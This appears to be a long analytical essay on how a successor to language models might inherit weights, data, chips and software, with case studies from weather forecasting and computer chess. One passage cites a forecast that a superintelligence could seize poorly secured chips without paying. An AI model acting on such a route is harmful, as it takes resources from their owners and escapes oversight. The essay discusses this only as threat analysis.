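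MiniMax's next model, M3, uses sparse attention rather than full attention everywhere or linear attention. It divides a text into blocks of 128 tokens and picks 16 of them for each new token, so attention covers at most 2,048 tokens however long the text is. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose this approach to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. They compared it with full attention in a 109-billion-parameter model, using 3 trillion training tokens. Scores were similar, and at a million tokens the sparse version wrote 7.6 times as fast. They also report that the method can convert a trained full-attention model with almost no loss.

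The software built for Transformers therefore favours successors that fit it, because they can reach customers soon after they work. Any other design has to be good enough to justify rewriting the software. This makes small steps more likely, and a design with a large advantage might stay unused until somebody pays for the rewriting.

### Who can inherit what

A laboratory that owns a leading model can use the model's weights, token probabilities and unpublished outputs, as well as the laboratory's own training environments and chips. Everyone else has to work with models whose owners have released the weights, or buy answers from closed models.

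Open models are a good substitute for most purposes. K3's weights are public, and in July 2026 it was less than three points behind the best model on the index above. An outsider can run it on their own chips, read its probabilities and correct a student model on the student's own text. That last step is the one that roughly doubled scores on long reasoning. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips, which a small company can rent.

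This supply depends on a few companies' decisions. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed releases and notes that Meta, once the main advocate of open models, reportedly planned to keep its next one closed at first. Baidu moved towards open releases after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

Open data also comes with conditions. One collection that Nvidia used for Ultra contained more than 97,000 recorded web searches. Nvidia dropped every example whose sources lacked clearance for commercial use, which left about 21,700.

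Buying a model's answers to use as training data is cheap. DeepSeek's student models learned from about 4 billion tokens, which would cost \$60,000 at the \$15 per million tokens that Moonshot charges for K3's output. The obstacle is that companies that sell access to closed models generally forbid customers to train competing models on the answers.

In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens from Claude. That is 25 times what DeepSeek needed to train its student models, but less than half a percent of the 29.2 trillion tokens used to pretrain MiniMax's M2. So if the accusation is right, Claude's text was probably most valuable in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good text can change a model's behaviour a lot.

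Such a dispute is hard to contain because companies train models on other models' outputs. Nvidia trained Ultra on text generated by DeepSeek and MiniMax models. If those models had been trained on Claude's outputs, some of the knowledge in those outputs could have reached Ultra, even though Nvidia used only open models to generate its text.

If a closed laboratory sold its best model only to selected customers, developers elsewhere would have to train a successor on the outputs of an older or weaker model. Epoch AI estimates that training on a model's outputs gives a several-fold saving, which suggests that the restriction would slow outside developers but not stop them.

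### When the law counts computation

A regulation that applies only above a certain amount of training compute could fail to cover a successor that inherited much of its ability. Training the largest of DeepSeek's student models on R1's examples took one 5,000th of the computation used to train R1.

Lawmakers could count the computation used to write the training data, but this adds little. Writing Nano's 2.1 trillion tokens with a model of 3 billion active parameters took about

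$$2\times(3\times10^{9})\times(2.1\times10^{12})\approx1.3\times10^{22}\ \text{operations}$$

by the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token. Nano's own pretraining took about $4.8\times10^{23}$, so the total rises by less than 3%.

Counting the teacher's training makes a larger difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about $6.5\times10^{23}$ operations. Adding that would more than double Nano's total. But counting teachers' training becomes unworkable when the data comes from many models, some of which were themselves trained on other models' output. A simpler rule would cover any model distilled from a covered one, though regulators would then have to decide how much text from another model makes a model count as distilled.

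Neither rule would cover a successor that didn't need a teacher model. If Byrnes is right that about $2\times10^{22}$ operations are enough for a human-level AI, no threshold designed for today's language models would apply to it. Training Nano, a small model by current standards, took more than 20 times as many operations.

### Inside and outside

Companies that want to replace language models, such as Ineffable Intelligence, Oak Lab and LeCun's company, would gain less from access to existing language models, because text is less useful to the systems they want to build. Computing power is a bigger barrier for them. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, by Epoch AI's figures.

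A leading laboratory that invented a successor could move it to its largest data centre as soon as managers agreed. The public might first hear of it when the company released the finished system. An outsider going from $10^{22}$ operations to $10^{24}$ and then $10^{26}$ would normally have to raise money or sell a product between the steps. Investors, suppliers and competitors would see a working system at each size, so the improvement would look more gradual.

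Some outsiders already have the money for a large run. At an assumed rent of \$3 per chip-hour, the run of $10^{26}$ operations on 100,000 chips would cost about \$210 million. The \$1.1 billion that Ineffable raised in April 2026 would pay for five such runs, if the company could get the chips and spent its money on nothing else. Investors provided the money before the company had a product, so competitors can learn little from the investment about whether the method works.

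An outsider's lead might also be short. Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of computing power can copy those with little, as well as the other way round. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. If a start-up showed that a new paradigm worked, the largest laboratories could probably copy it in a similar time and then train it on far more chips, so the biggest jump could come from their copy.

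Leading laboratories also have reasons to be slow to adopt new methods. Epoch AI suggests that they tend to stick to proven ones because a failed run costs them many times more than it costs companies with little computing power, which can gain more from risky ideas. But the larger laboratories have not always been too cautious, since modern language models and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI.

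Moving to a large data centre does not guarantee a smooth training run either. Nvidia had already trained two smaller models in the same family as Nemotron 3 Ultra, but Ultra's training went wrong after about 8 trillion tokens and again after about 16 trillion. Nvidia traced the first failure to a loss of numerical precision but never found the cause of the second, and it cut the run short at 20 trillion tokens.

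Reusing old settings can also lower a model's performance. A model of the new design that the Qwen team trained with the settings from Qwen3.5 averaged 56.4% on seven tests. With settings fitted to the new design and training algorithm, including twice as much text per update and 2.6 times the learning rate, the model averaged 60.6%. The two designs are similar, and the team already knew how to measure which settings were best. For a very different learner, even a laboratory with all the chips it needed might have to spend months finding good settings before its first large run showed what the method could do.

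## Data centres, chips, software and AI engineers

Even a learner that has no use for old weights or model-written text needs electricity, chips and software. In the two-line model, inherited compute made the successor's rise steeper as well as earlier, so how suddenly a successor arrives could depend heavily on how well existing equipment suits it.

### The parts of an AI data centre

Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical American AI data centre whose computing equipment can draw one gigawatt. It comes to about \$8.5 billion, with the price of the equipment spread over its working life. Servers, which contain the chips, account for 60% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The building and the network are the other two large items. Electricity is a small one. With Epoch AI's figures for cooling and other overheads (a factor of 1.14), average use (71%) and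 price, a year's supply costs

$$10^6\ \text{kW}\times1.14\times0.71\times8{,}760\ \text{hours}\times0.0834\ \text{dollars}\approx5.9\times10^8\ \text{dollars}$$

or about 7% of the total.

In the model, each dollar spent on servers and network equipment adds 24 cents to annual costs, and each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents. If capital costs 9% a year, these figures imply that the equipment lasts about 5.5 years and the buildings about 14.

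| Part | Share of yearly cost | Working life | Dependence on the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Electricity 7%, land far less | Decades | None |
| Building and cooling | One of the three largest items | About 14 years | Almost none |
| Network | One of the three largest items | About 5.5 years | Slight |
| Servers and chips | 60% | About 5.5 years | Moderate |
| Software | Not in the model | Engineers revise it constantly | Strong in places |

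The parts that take longest to build are therefore the easiest to reuse. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by Bernstein, an investment research firm, that mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third of the cost of construction. Generators and turbines account for about 6%, electrical transformers 5%, backup power 4% and cooling 4%. All of this equipment would work with any chip.

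Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, and the processor itself only 13% to 14%. Any large network needs memory, whatever its design, so most of the component cost isn't specific to language models.

Owners still have a good reason to prefer methods that run on their existing servers. The model's yearly cost would rise to about \$13 billion if servers and network equipment lasted only three years, and fall to \$7 billion if they lasted seven.

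### What the chips do well

An Nvidia H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses to compare chips. But it can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. To stay busy, it has to do this many operations for each byte it reads:

$$\frac{1.979\times10^{15}}{3.35\times10^{12}}\approx590$$

When a language model writes one token for one user, it uses each weight for two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a weight takes up one byte, and the chip can do 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, the chip runs at 2/590 of its top speed, or about 0.3%. If the server handles 295 users together, it can read each weight once and apply it to all of them, which keeps the chip fully busy. This is why large matrix multiplications over batches of similar work are fast.

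The chips are also fastest with low-precision numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Its 8-bit matrix arithmetic is about 30 times faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use the chip's special circuits for multiplying matrices. A method that needs precise numbers, or that does something other than multiply matrices, can't use most of the chip's speed.

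Linear attention looks like a bad fit at first, because it updates its memory one token at a time. During training, however, the whole text is already there, so developers can process it in chunks. Suppose the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of one chunk, and $S_0$ is the memory before the chunk begins. In the simplest version, the outputs are

$$O=QS_0^\top+\big(QK^\top\odot M\big)V$$

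where $M$ blanks out later tokens. Everything here except the blanking is a matrix multiplication or a sum of two matrices, so linear attention can use the same circuits as a Transformer. MiniMax's trouble with chips that sat waiting for memory shows that the fit isn't perfect.

Diffusion suits the chips very well. A model that works on a block of 32 tokens uses each weight 64 times, instead of twice, each time the chip reads it from memory. With a single user, the chip can therefore run at about 11% of its top speed instead of 0.3%. Much of this advantage disappears on a busy server.

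Other methods, such as networks in which most weights are zero, could run poorly on today's chips. If nine tenths of the weights are zero, a chip could in theory skip nine tenths of the arithmetic, but if the zeros are scattered at random, finding the remaining weights can take longer than the arithmetic it saves. Nvidia's chips can skip zeros only in a regular pattern, two in every group of four weights, which at best doubles the speed. Mixtures of experts avoid the problem because they skip whole blocks of weights.

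Irregular methods, which follow different steps for each problem, are slow for a related reason. An Nvidia chip runs its threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together, so when half a group needs a different instruction, the two halves run one after the other. Spiking networks have both problems. Their artificial neurons, like real ones, stay inactive until they have received enough input and then send a brief pulse. An ordinary chip either handles each pulse as a tiny separate job or recalculates every neuron at every moment, which loses the computation saved by leaving neurons inactive. Intel and others have built experimental chips for such networks, but very few exist.

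A network that keeps learning while it works may be the most important example of a bad fit with existing chips. One set of fixed weights can serve hundreds of users at once. If every copy changes its own weights as it learns, the server has to read a separate set for each copy. Suppose each copy has 50 billion weights of one byte. An H100 can read them all 67 times a second, which allows 6.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of the chip's top speed.

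This matters for Byrnes's forecast because he expects the successor to learn continuously. *Foom & Doom 1* also predicts that training will be easy to spread over many chips, so that a new system would go from random weights to the level of an adult in perhaps a couple of weeks. Both could be true if many copies sent their updates to one shared set of weights. Alternatively, the copies could share most weights and each store only its own small changes. If every copy needs a completely separate set of weights, today's chips will be much less useful to the successor.

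### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker says that a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea delayed by unsuitable hardware. The basic methods for training them existed by the 1980s, but they became successful only after researchers began to use graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

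The same thing could be happening now to a method that somebody has already published. If it could use only 0.3% of a chip's computing power, it would have a roughly 300-fold disadvantage, enough to hide the successor's hundredfold advantage in the two-line model. Its inventor would report a slow program with mediocre results, and few people would try it again.

Because of the hardware lottery, methods badly suited to existing chips tend to stay obscure, and the successors that attract attention will mostly be ones that run well on those chips. A successor that overtakes language models will therefore probably reuse the hardware well, even though a random idea for a new paradigm may not. It could use existing data centres straight away, which could make the change more sudden.

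How long the lottery's results last depends on how quickly the industry replaces its chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that pace, the chips in use today would provide less than 40% of the world's capacity in a year and about 15% in two. A single design can also spread quickly. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that in one quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped chips for Google that together had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

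Designing a chip usually takes years, and the designers listen to their biggest customers. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's \$100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's chief financial officer, reports that Anthropic works with Amazon's chip designers to influence their plans. The next chips will suit language models because revenue from those models will pay for them.

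Li's comparison shows how this favours language models. Raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run language models as agents grew 4.6-fold. The extra factor of 1.8 reflects improvements that matter when serving such models, and a very different successor might benefit little from them.

A method badly suited to existing chips might eventually get a chip designed for it. This would remove its handicap within one generation of hardware, which could cause a large jump in performance. However, few of the new chips would be available at first, and orders for a new kind of processor are hard to keep secret, so competitors would probably have some warning.

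### Chips built only for Transformers

Chips can be much more specialised than Nvidia's. In 2024, the American start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the Transformer built into its circuits. This design made the chip faster but unable to run older kinds of network. The company called this a bet and said its chips would be useless if another architecture replaced the Transformer.

Etched raised \$700 million at a valuation of \$21 billion in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI chip start-up Etched raises \$700m at \$21bn valuation* (2026). It had shipped its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street the month before, and it had more than \$1 billion in contracts. It now emphasises two technologies, running chips at low voltage and pooling memory across a whole cluster, and neither has to be specific to Transformers. According to Udinmwen's *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after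 betting on custom AI inference chips* (2026), Etched's chips are for running models, not training them.

These orders are small for the industry. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost \$10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, so Etched's \$1 billion equals about nine days of that spending. At that scale, transformer-only chips could not stop a successor from finding hardware.

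The spread of hybrid models has also made the original bet on chips that run only standard attention riskier, because such chips could not run the linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3. If specialised chips did become most of the world's supply, a successor would need new chips first, so the change would be slower and easier to see coming.

### How many copies could run

Developers would want chips to train a successor and then to run it. Nobody knows how much computation one copy would need to work at human speed, but Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations a second would be enough. A data centre with 100,000 chips that each do $10^{15}$ operations a second provides $10^{20}$ in total. If each copy needs between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$, the data centre could run 100,000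 to a million copies at full use.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If capacity grew 2.6-fold again in 2026, the total is now equivalent to about 40 million H100s. At roughly $2\times10^{15}$ operations a second per H100, they could do about $8\times10^{22}$ operations a second.

The table shows how the number of copies falls under less generous assumptions. In it, each H100-equivalent has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, the same as an actual H100.

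| Assumption | Copies at $10^{14}$ operations a second | Copies at $10^{15}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip runs at top speed | 800 million | 80 million |
| Chips run at 20% of top speed | 160 million | 16 million |
| The same, and each copy needs 40 GB of its own | 80 million | 16 million |
| The same, but each copy needs 1,000 GB | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |

Byrnes's "hundreds of millions" of copies fits only the most favourable assumptions in the table. The last row describes a learner with a trillion weights of its own, which would fill more than 12 chips. Even 3.2 million copies may be too many. If each copy had to read all its weights at every step, its chips could run about 42 steps a second, or about $8\times10^{13}$ operations a second. That is slightly below the lower estimate of what a copy needs and far below the higher one.

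Still, 3 million tireless workers would be a large addition to any field of research. Working all 168 hours of the week, they would do as much as about 13 million people who work 40 hours.

### Would the chips be free?

Almost none of these chips are idle. Demand for language models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it (Sevilla, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). In April 2026, Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company did not have enough servers (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

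Laboratories could train a successor without taking chips away from customers, because they already set many aside for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it divided its compute that year about evenly between research and customers. A run on 100,000 chips would take up roughly a ninth of the research half. Anthropic protects its research share even when customers suffer. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in an interview that there is a "level of compute for model development that we will not go below", as quoted in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's \$100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

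Running the successor in large numbers would be harder. The five best-equipped laboratories together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the world's total. If OpenAI had used all its chips at 20% of their top speed, it could have run between 700,000 and 7 million copies, but it would have had to switch off ChatGPT. A laboratory also does not control all of its capacity. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models too, and the *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a laboratory may be unable to move the chips behind those services to research.

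A laboratory that needed more chips than it had would have to outbid other users, which might be easy. An H100 rented for a little over \$2 an hour in 2024. If one copy of the AI needs one chip and does work worth \$50 an hour, its owner could pay ten times that rent and still make a profit. Rents would rise, and other users would give up their chips as their contracts ended. Most of these chips are in the United States, which received 72% of the computing power added since 2022, while China received about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

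The first large training run could happen very quickly, but copies would probably take months to spread across the world's data centres, and their spread would be visible in the price of compute. The exception is a successor that takes chips without paying for them. Byrnes counts poorly secured chips among the opportunities a superintelligence could exploit.

Outsiders would find it harder to notice a switch inside a laboratory. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks. In one invented example, 64% goes to research that makes AI more capable, 19% goes to customers and 7% sits idle. Such a report would show chips moving from customers to research, but not researchers switching from language models to something else, because both count as the same kind of research.

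### Compute as a research resource

Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that the final training run accounts for a surprisingly small part of a laboratory's chip use. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under $10^{26}$ operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

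The two statements are consistent because a single training run can use a small share of a company's computing capacity. At $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second per chip, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes 69 million chip-hours. The chips that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.19 million H100s, provide 10.4 billion chip-hours a year, so the run would use less than 1% of a year's capacity. Much of the rest goes to serving customers and to the experiments that produce better algorithms.

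*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But the figure is only for "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

The capacity to run many experiments may matter more to a successor than the capacity for one giant run. A test of $10^{22}$ operations takes about 7,000 chip-hours. The half of OpenAI's fleet used for research could run about 3,000 such tests a day, provided its researchers had that many ideas worth testing. A small group with a few hundred chips would need a day for each. Once a new method looked promising, a large laboratory could therefore fix its early problems far faster than the people who invented it. That would raise $s$ in the two-line model well before the method reached its largest scale.

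As algorithms improve, a legal threshold of $10^{26}$ operations can miss capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers apply from $10^{25}$ operations instead, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

### Software and AI engineers

Software depends on the Transformer more than any other asset in a data centre, though not all of it does. Programs that divide work among thousands of chips, move data between them and restart failed jobs would serve almost any large network. Programs that compute attention or store earlier tokens for each user would be useless to a learner without attention. Developers also need versions of their software for different chips. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Amazon's probably made up about half of its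 capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025.

Rewriting software used to take long enough to hold back a new method, but in 2026 it became much quicker. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). The engineer who did most of the work, with a team supporting him, said the AI cost about \$120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

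In both projects, engineers could check each new piece against an old program that already worked. A new paradigm would partly lack this advantage, but a researcher's slow, simple version of the method can serve a similar purpose. An AI can then write a fast version for a particular chip and automatically test whether the outputs match and how much time it saves. Byrnes guessed that adapting an early program in this way could make it 20 times as fast. If AI can do this in weeks, the software half of Hooker's lottery will matter less, because unsuitable software will delay a successor much less than it would have in 2020.

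Automatic tests help less when nobody knows what the right result is. If a new kind of network stops learning halfway through a run, its engineers may not know whether the code, the settings or the idea is at fault. Nvidia never found the cause of the second failure in Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, even though it had used the design before.

Evidence on whether AI speeds up research as a whole is mixed, even within one company. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview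 published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The two accounts may both be true. If each new advance is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a lot of the work while the overall rate of progress stays the same. The company had also released new models between the two accounts, and an executive giving an interview has reasons to sound optimistic. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements. At Anthropic, where progress seems to have sped up, much of the evidence that METR saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular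 figures on how much of its research is done by AI and how it allocates compute, which would make such claims easier to check.

None of these figures separates work on language models from work on anything else. Byrnes could accept all of them and still regard language models as useful tools, since he would expect good tools to port code and speed it up. Language models would matter much more if they could also invent the new method, but neither the rewrites nor the laboratories' statements show whether they can. Even if people invent it, AI engineers can shorten the work of getting it onto 100,000 chips, which falls in the period when a successor is catching up.

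## Earlier changes of method in AI, weather forecasting and other industries

No successor to language models has arrived yet, but new methods have overtaken old ones in other fields. Weather forecasting, chess, Go and machine translation are useful cases because people scored the old and new methods on the same scale and recorded much of what the new method inherited. The selection is biased, because the new method succeeded in all four cases and few people keep such careful records of methods that inherited a lot but failed. These cases can show how a change may happen, but not how often new methods succeed or how sudden the next change will be.

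### Weather models that learned from their predecessor

Meteorologists traditionally forecast the weather by dividing the atmosphere into a grid and solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best programs of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Newer systems use neural networks that learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes. Most predict the next few hours and repeat that step to forecast days ahead.

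They learned mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. It covers every hour since 1979, at about a million points around the globe and 37 levels of the atmosphere, according to Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020), in *WeatherBench*. No set of instruments measures the air in 38 million places at once. To fill the gaps, ECMWF looks for the state of the atmosphere $x_0$ that best fits both an earlier forecast and the observations from the following hours. In simplified form, it minimises

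$$J(x_0)=(x_0-x_b)^\top B^{-1}(x_0-x_b)+\sum_i\big(y_i-H(M_i(x_0))\big)^\top R^{-1}\big(y_i-H(M_i(x_0))\big)$$

Here $x_b$ is the earlier forecast and $y_i$ are the observations at time $i$. The physics-based model $M_i$ advances the state to time $i$, and $H$ converts that state into what the instruments would measure. The matrices $B$ and $R$ give the typical size of errors in the forecast and the instruments. For example, suppose the earlier forecast for one place is 10 degrees, with an expected squared error of 1, and a thermometer there reads 12, with an expected squared error of 3. The best compromise is 10.5 degrees.

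ERA5 is therefore partly the output of the old method, but with real observations correcting it all the time.

The first networks were poor. In 2018, Dueben and Bauer trained one on a grid with points 6 degrees apart, and it could not beat a physics-based model running on a similarly coarse grid. Rasp and Thuerey (2020), in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, compared later attempts with the IFS. The table gives typical errors in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up. (The original figures are in other units, and dividing by the strength of gravity turns them into metres.)

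| Method | Error after 3 days | Error after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that nothing changes | 95 m | 105 m |
| Network by Weyn and colleagues (2020) | 38 m | 62 m |
| Best of Rasp and Thuerey's networks | 27 m | 51 m |
| IFS on a coarse grid | 27 m | 47 m |
| IFS as used for real forecasts | 16 m | 34 m |

In three-day forecasts, the best network's error was still 74% larger than that of the full IFS. Rasp and Thuerey thought that learning from data alone was unlikely to close the gap, because there was too little past weather data.

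They had already used the old method to produce more training data. They first trained their network on 150 years of weather simulated by a climate model, and then on ERA5. This cut the three-day error to 27 metres, from 32 metres with ERA5 alone. A network trained only on the simulation did almost as well as one trained only on ERA5, with an error of 33 metres. Most of what the network could learn about how the atmosphere moves was therefore available from a physics-based program, without any record of real weather.

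The gap closed within two and a half years. In February 2022, *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* reported a network about as good as the physics-based models when scored on a one-degree grid. In December 2022, Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* beat the most accurate single forecast in operational use on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

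ECMWF then tested a rival network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, from the same starting conditions as the IFS. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) found it highly competitive, but its forecasts were too smooth and poor at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. Training a network to minimise squared error naturally makes its forecasts smooth. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. Forecasting all the rain for one town gives a total squared error of either 0 or 800, which averages 400. Forecasting 10 millimetres for both always gives 200, so the network learns to predict a weak storm in both towns.

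ECMWF built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and put it into regular service in February 2025. Its training data came from the old weather models, and part of its architecture, a Transformer with sliding-window attention, came from language models. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, report that training took about three days. A ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts AIFS's energy use at about a thousandth of a conventional system's.

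By 2026, AIFS outperformed the IFS on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that its errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% smaller. Its rain forecasts were as good as those the IFS made half a day to a day closer to the event. Weather forecasting has traditionally gained about one day of useful range per decade, so this improvement equals roughly five to ten years of earlier progress. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the IFS, but it still underestimates their strength.

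The networks went from clearly behind to ahead in less than two and a half years, and within five years of the first attempts. ECMWF put its own network into regular service about two years later. The jump was large by the field's standards, but anyone who followed the published scores could have expected it from early 2022.

AIFS also shows a student outperforming the best teacher in the world, which the experiments with language models did not show. This was possible because AIFS learned from a reconstruction of what happened next, including observations that no forecaster had at the time, rather than from the old system's forecasts. A successor to language models might benefit in the same way from outputs that something else has checked, such as programs that passed their tests or proofs that a computer verified, whereas unchecked answers would be more like the old forecasts.

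### A newcomer that still needs the old system

A weather forecast has to start from the current state of the whole atmosphere, which AIFS cannot yet estimate. It uses ECMWF's analysis instead, which the IFS produces in much the same way as ERA5. *AIFS* (2024) notes that data-driven models in general have the same dependence.

As a result, improvements to the old system can break the new one. An ECMWF upgrade to the IFS changed the soil moisture in the starting conditions, and AIFS then predicted blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that ECMWF (2026) nicknamed "Rain Pox" in a talk. Rain makes soil wet, so the two usually appear together in the training data, and the network had partly learned that wet soil leads to rain. ECMWF corrected the starting conditions and retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture.

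It happened again with the IFS upgrade of May 2026, which changed the treatment of sea ice and the ocean. This time, ECMWF prepared AIFS by training it on five months of data from early versions of the upgrade. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in Arctic temperatures near the ground still rose by 30% compared with the old versions of both systems, when measured against the new analysis. The increase was smaller when measured against observations. AIFS still did much better than it would have without the extra training.

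The old method therefore remains in use, and ECMWF upgraded it on the same day as AIFS (ECMWF, 2026). The newest AIFS still trains on ERA5 before it learns from recent analyses. Some researchers are trying to end the dependence on such data. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) cites GraphDOP, a 2024 system that learns directly from observations and starts its forecasts from them.

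A successor to language models could be in a similar position if it relied on them to read documents, write its practice tasks or mark its answers. Its developers could not switch the old models off, and each new version of them might disrupt the successor in ways nobody had tested for. This dependence would slow the change at first, but would also leave a working alternative if the new system failed.

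### Chess: the old program absorbs the new method

A traditional chess program combines a search, which looks ahead through millions of possible continuations, with an evaluation, which scores the positions the search reaches. Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, long used an evaluation written by hand. In late 2017, DeepMind announced that its self-taught program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish. Other volunteers started Leela Chess Zero in 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero's method, and in 2019 Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a leading computer championship.

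That could have been the end of Stockfish. Instead, its developers replaced the handwritten evaluation with a small neural network of a type invented for shogi (Japanese chess). The network is called NNUE, and it is fast because its first layer is a simple sum. Each piece on each square contributes a stored vector $w$, so after an ordinary move the program only has to subtract one vector and add another:

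$$a_{\text{new}}=a_{\text{old}}-w_{\text{old square}}+w_{\text{new square}}$$

The network could therefore run on the ordinary processors that Stockfish already used, whereas Leela's much larger network needs a graphics card to play at full strength. With the network, Stockfish examined about half as many positions per second but evaluated them much more accurately.

The code entered the official project as an experimental branch in July 2020 and became part of the main program in August. Tests put the new version at least 80 Elo points ahead of the old one, according to Chess Programming Wiki, while Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reports the developers' figure of 100. In the Elo system, a lead of $\Delta$ points means an expected score of

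$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points is therefore worth 64% of the available points in a match.

The developers initially kept the old evaluation alongside the network. Stockfish used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, and the handwritten rules when one side was far ahead. *Stockfish NNUE*, a wiki article, credits this combination with another 20 points, because the old rules were faster and good enough for lopsided positions. The developers removed the handwritten evaluation completely about three years later.

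Stockfish also inherited data from its rival Leela Chess Zero, whose volunteers had spent years generating self-play games and released them under an open licence. A Leela contributor had the idea of training an NNUE network on these games. In June 2021, Stockfish adopted a network trained on them, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) records, and Leela Chess Zero welcomed the news in *The importance of open data* (2021). Stockfish 14 then combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish, and its developers called the free use of both collections essential.

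The only available figure for what Leela's data added comes from the title of a forum thread, *Leela data worth +20 elo*, so it is weak evidence. If the figure is right, this data from a rival added about a fifth as much as the new kind of evaluation did.

Stockfish gained about 400 Elo points between 2016 and 2021, or 80 a year. The neural network accounted for 100 of those points. Without it, the average would have been 60 a year, so the change of method was worth about 20 months of ordinary progress. Leela's data was worth about four months. A year later, Stockfish was still winning all the main computer chess tournaments.

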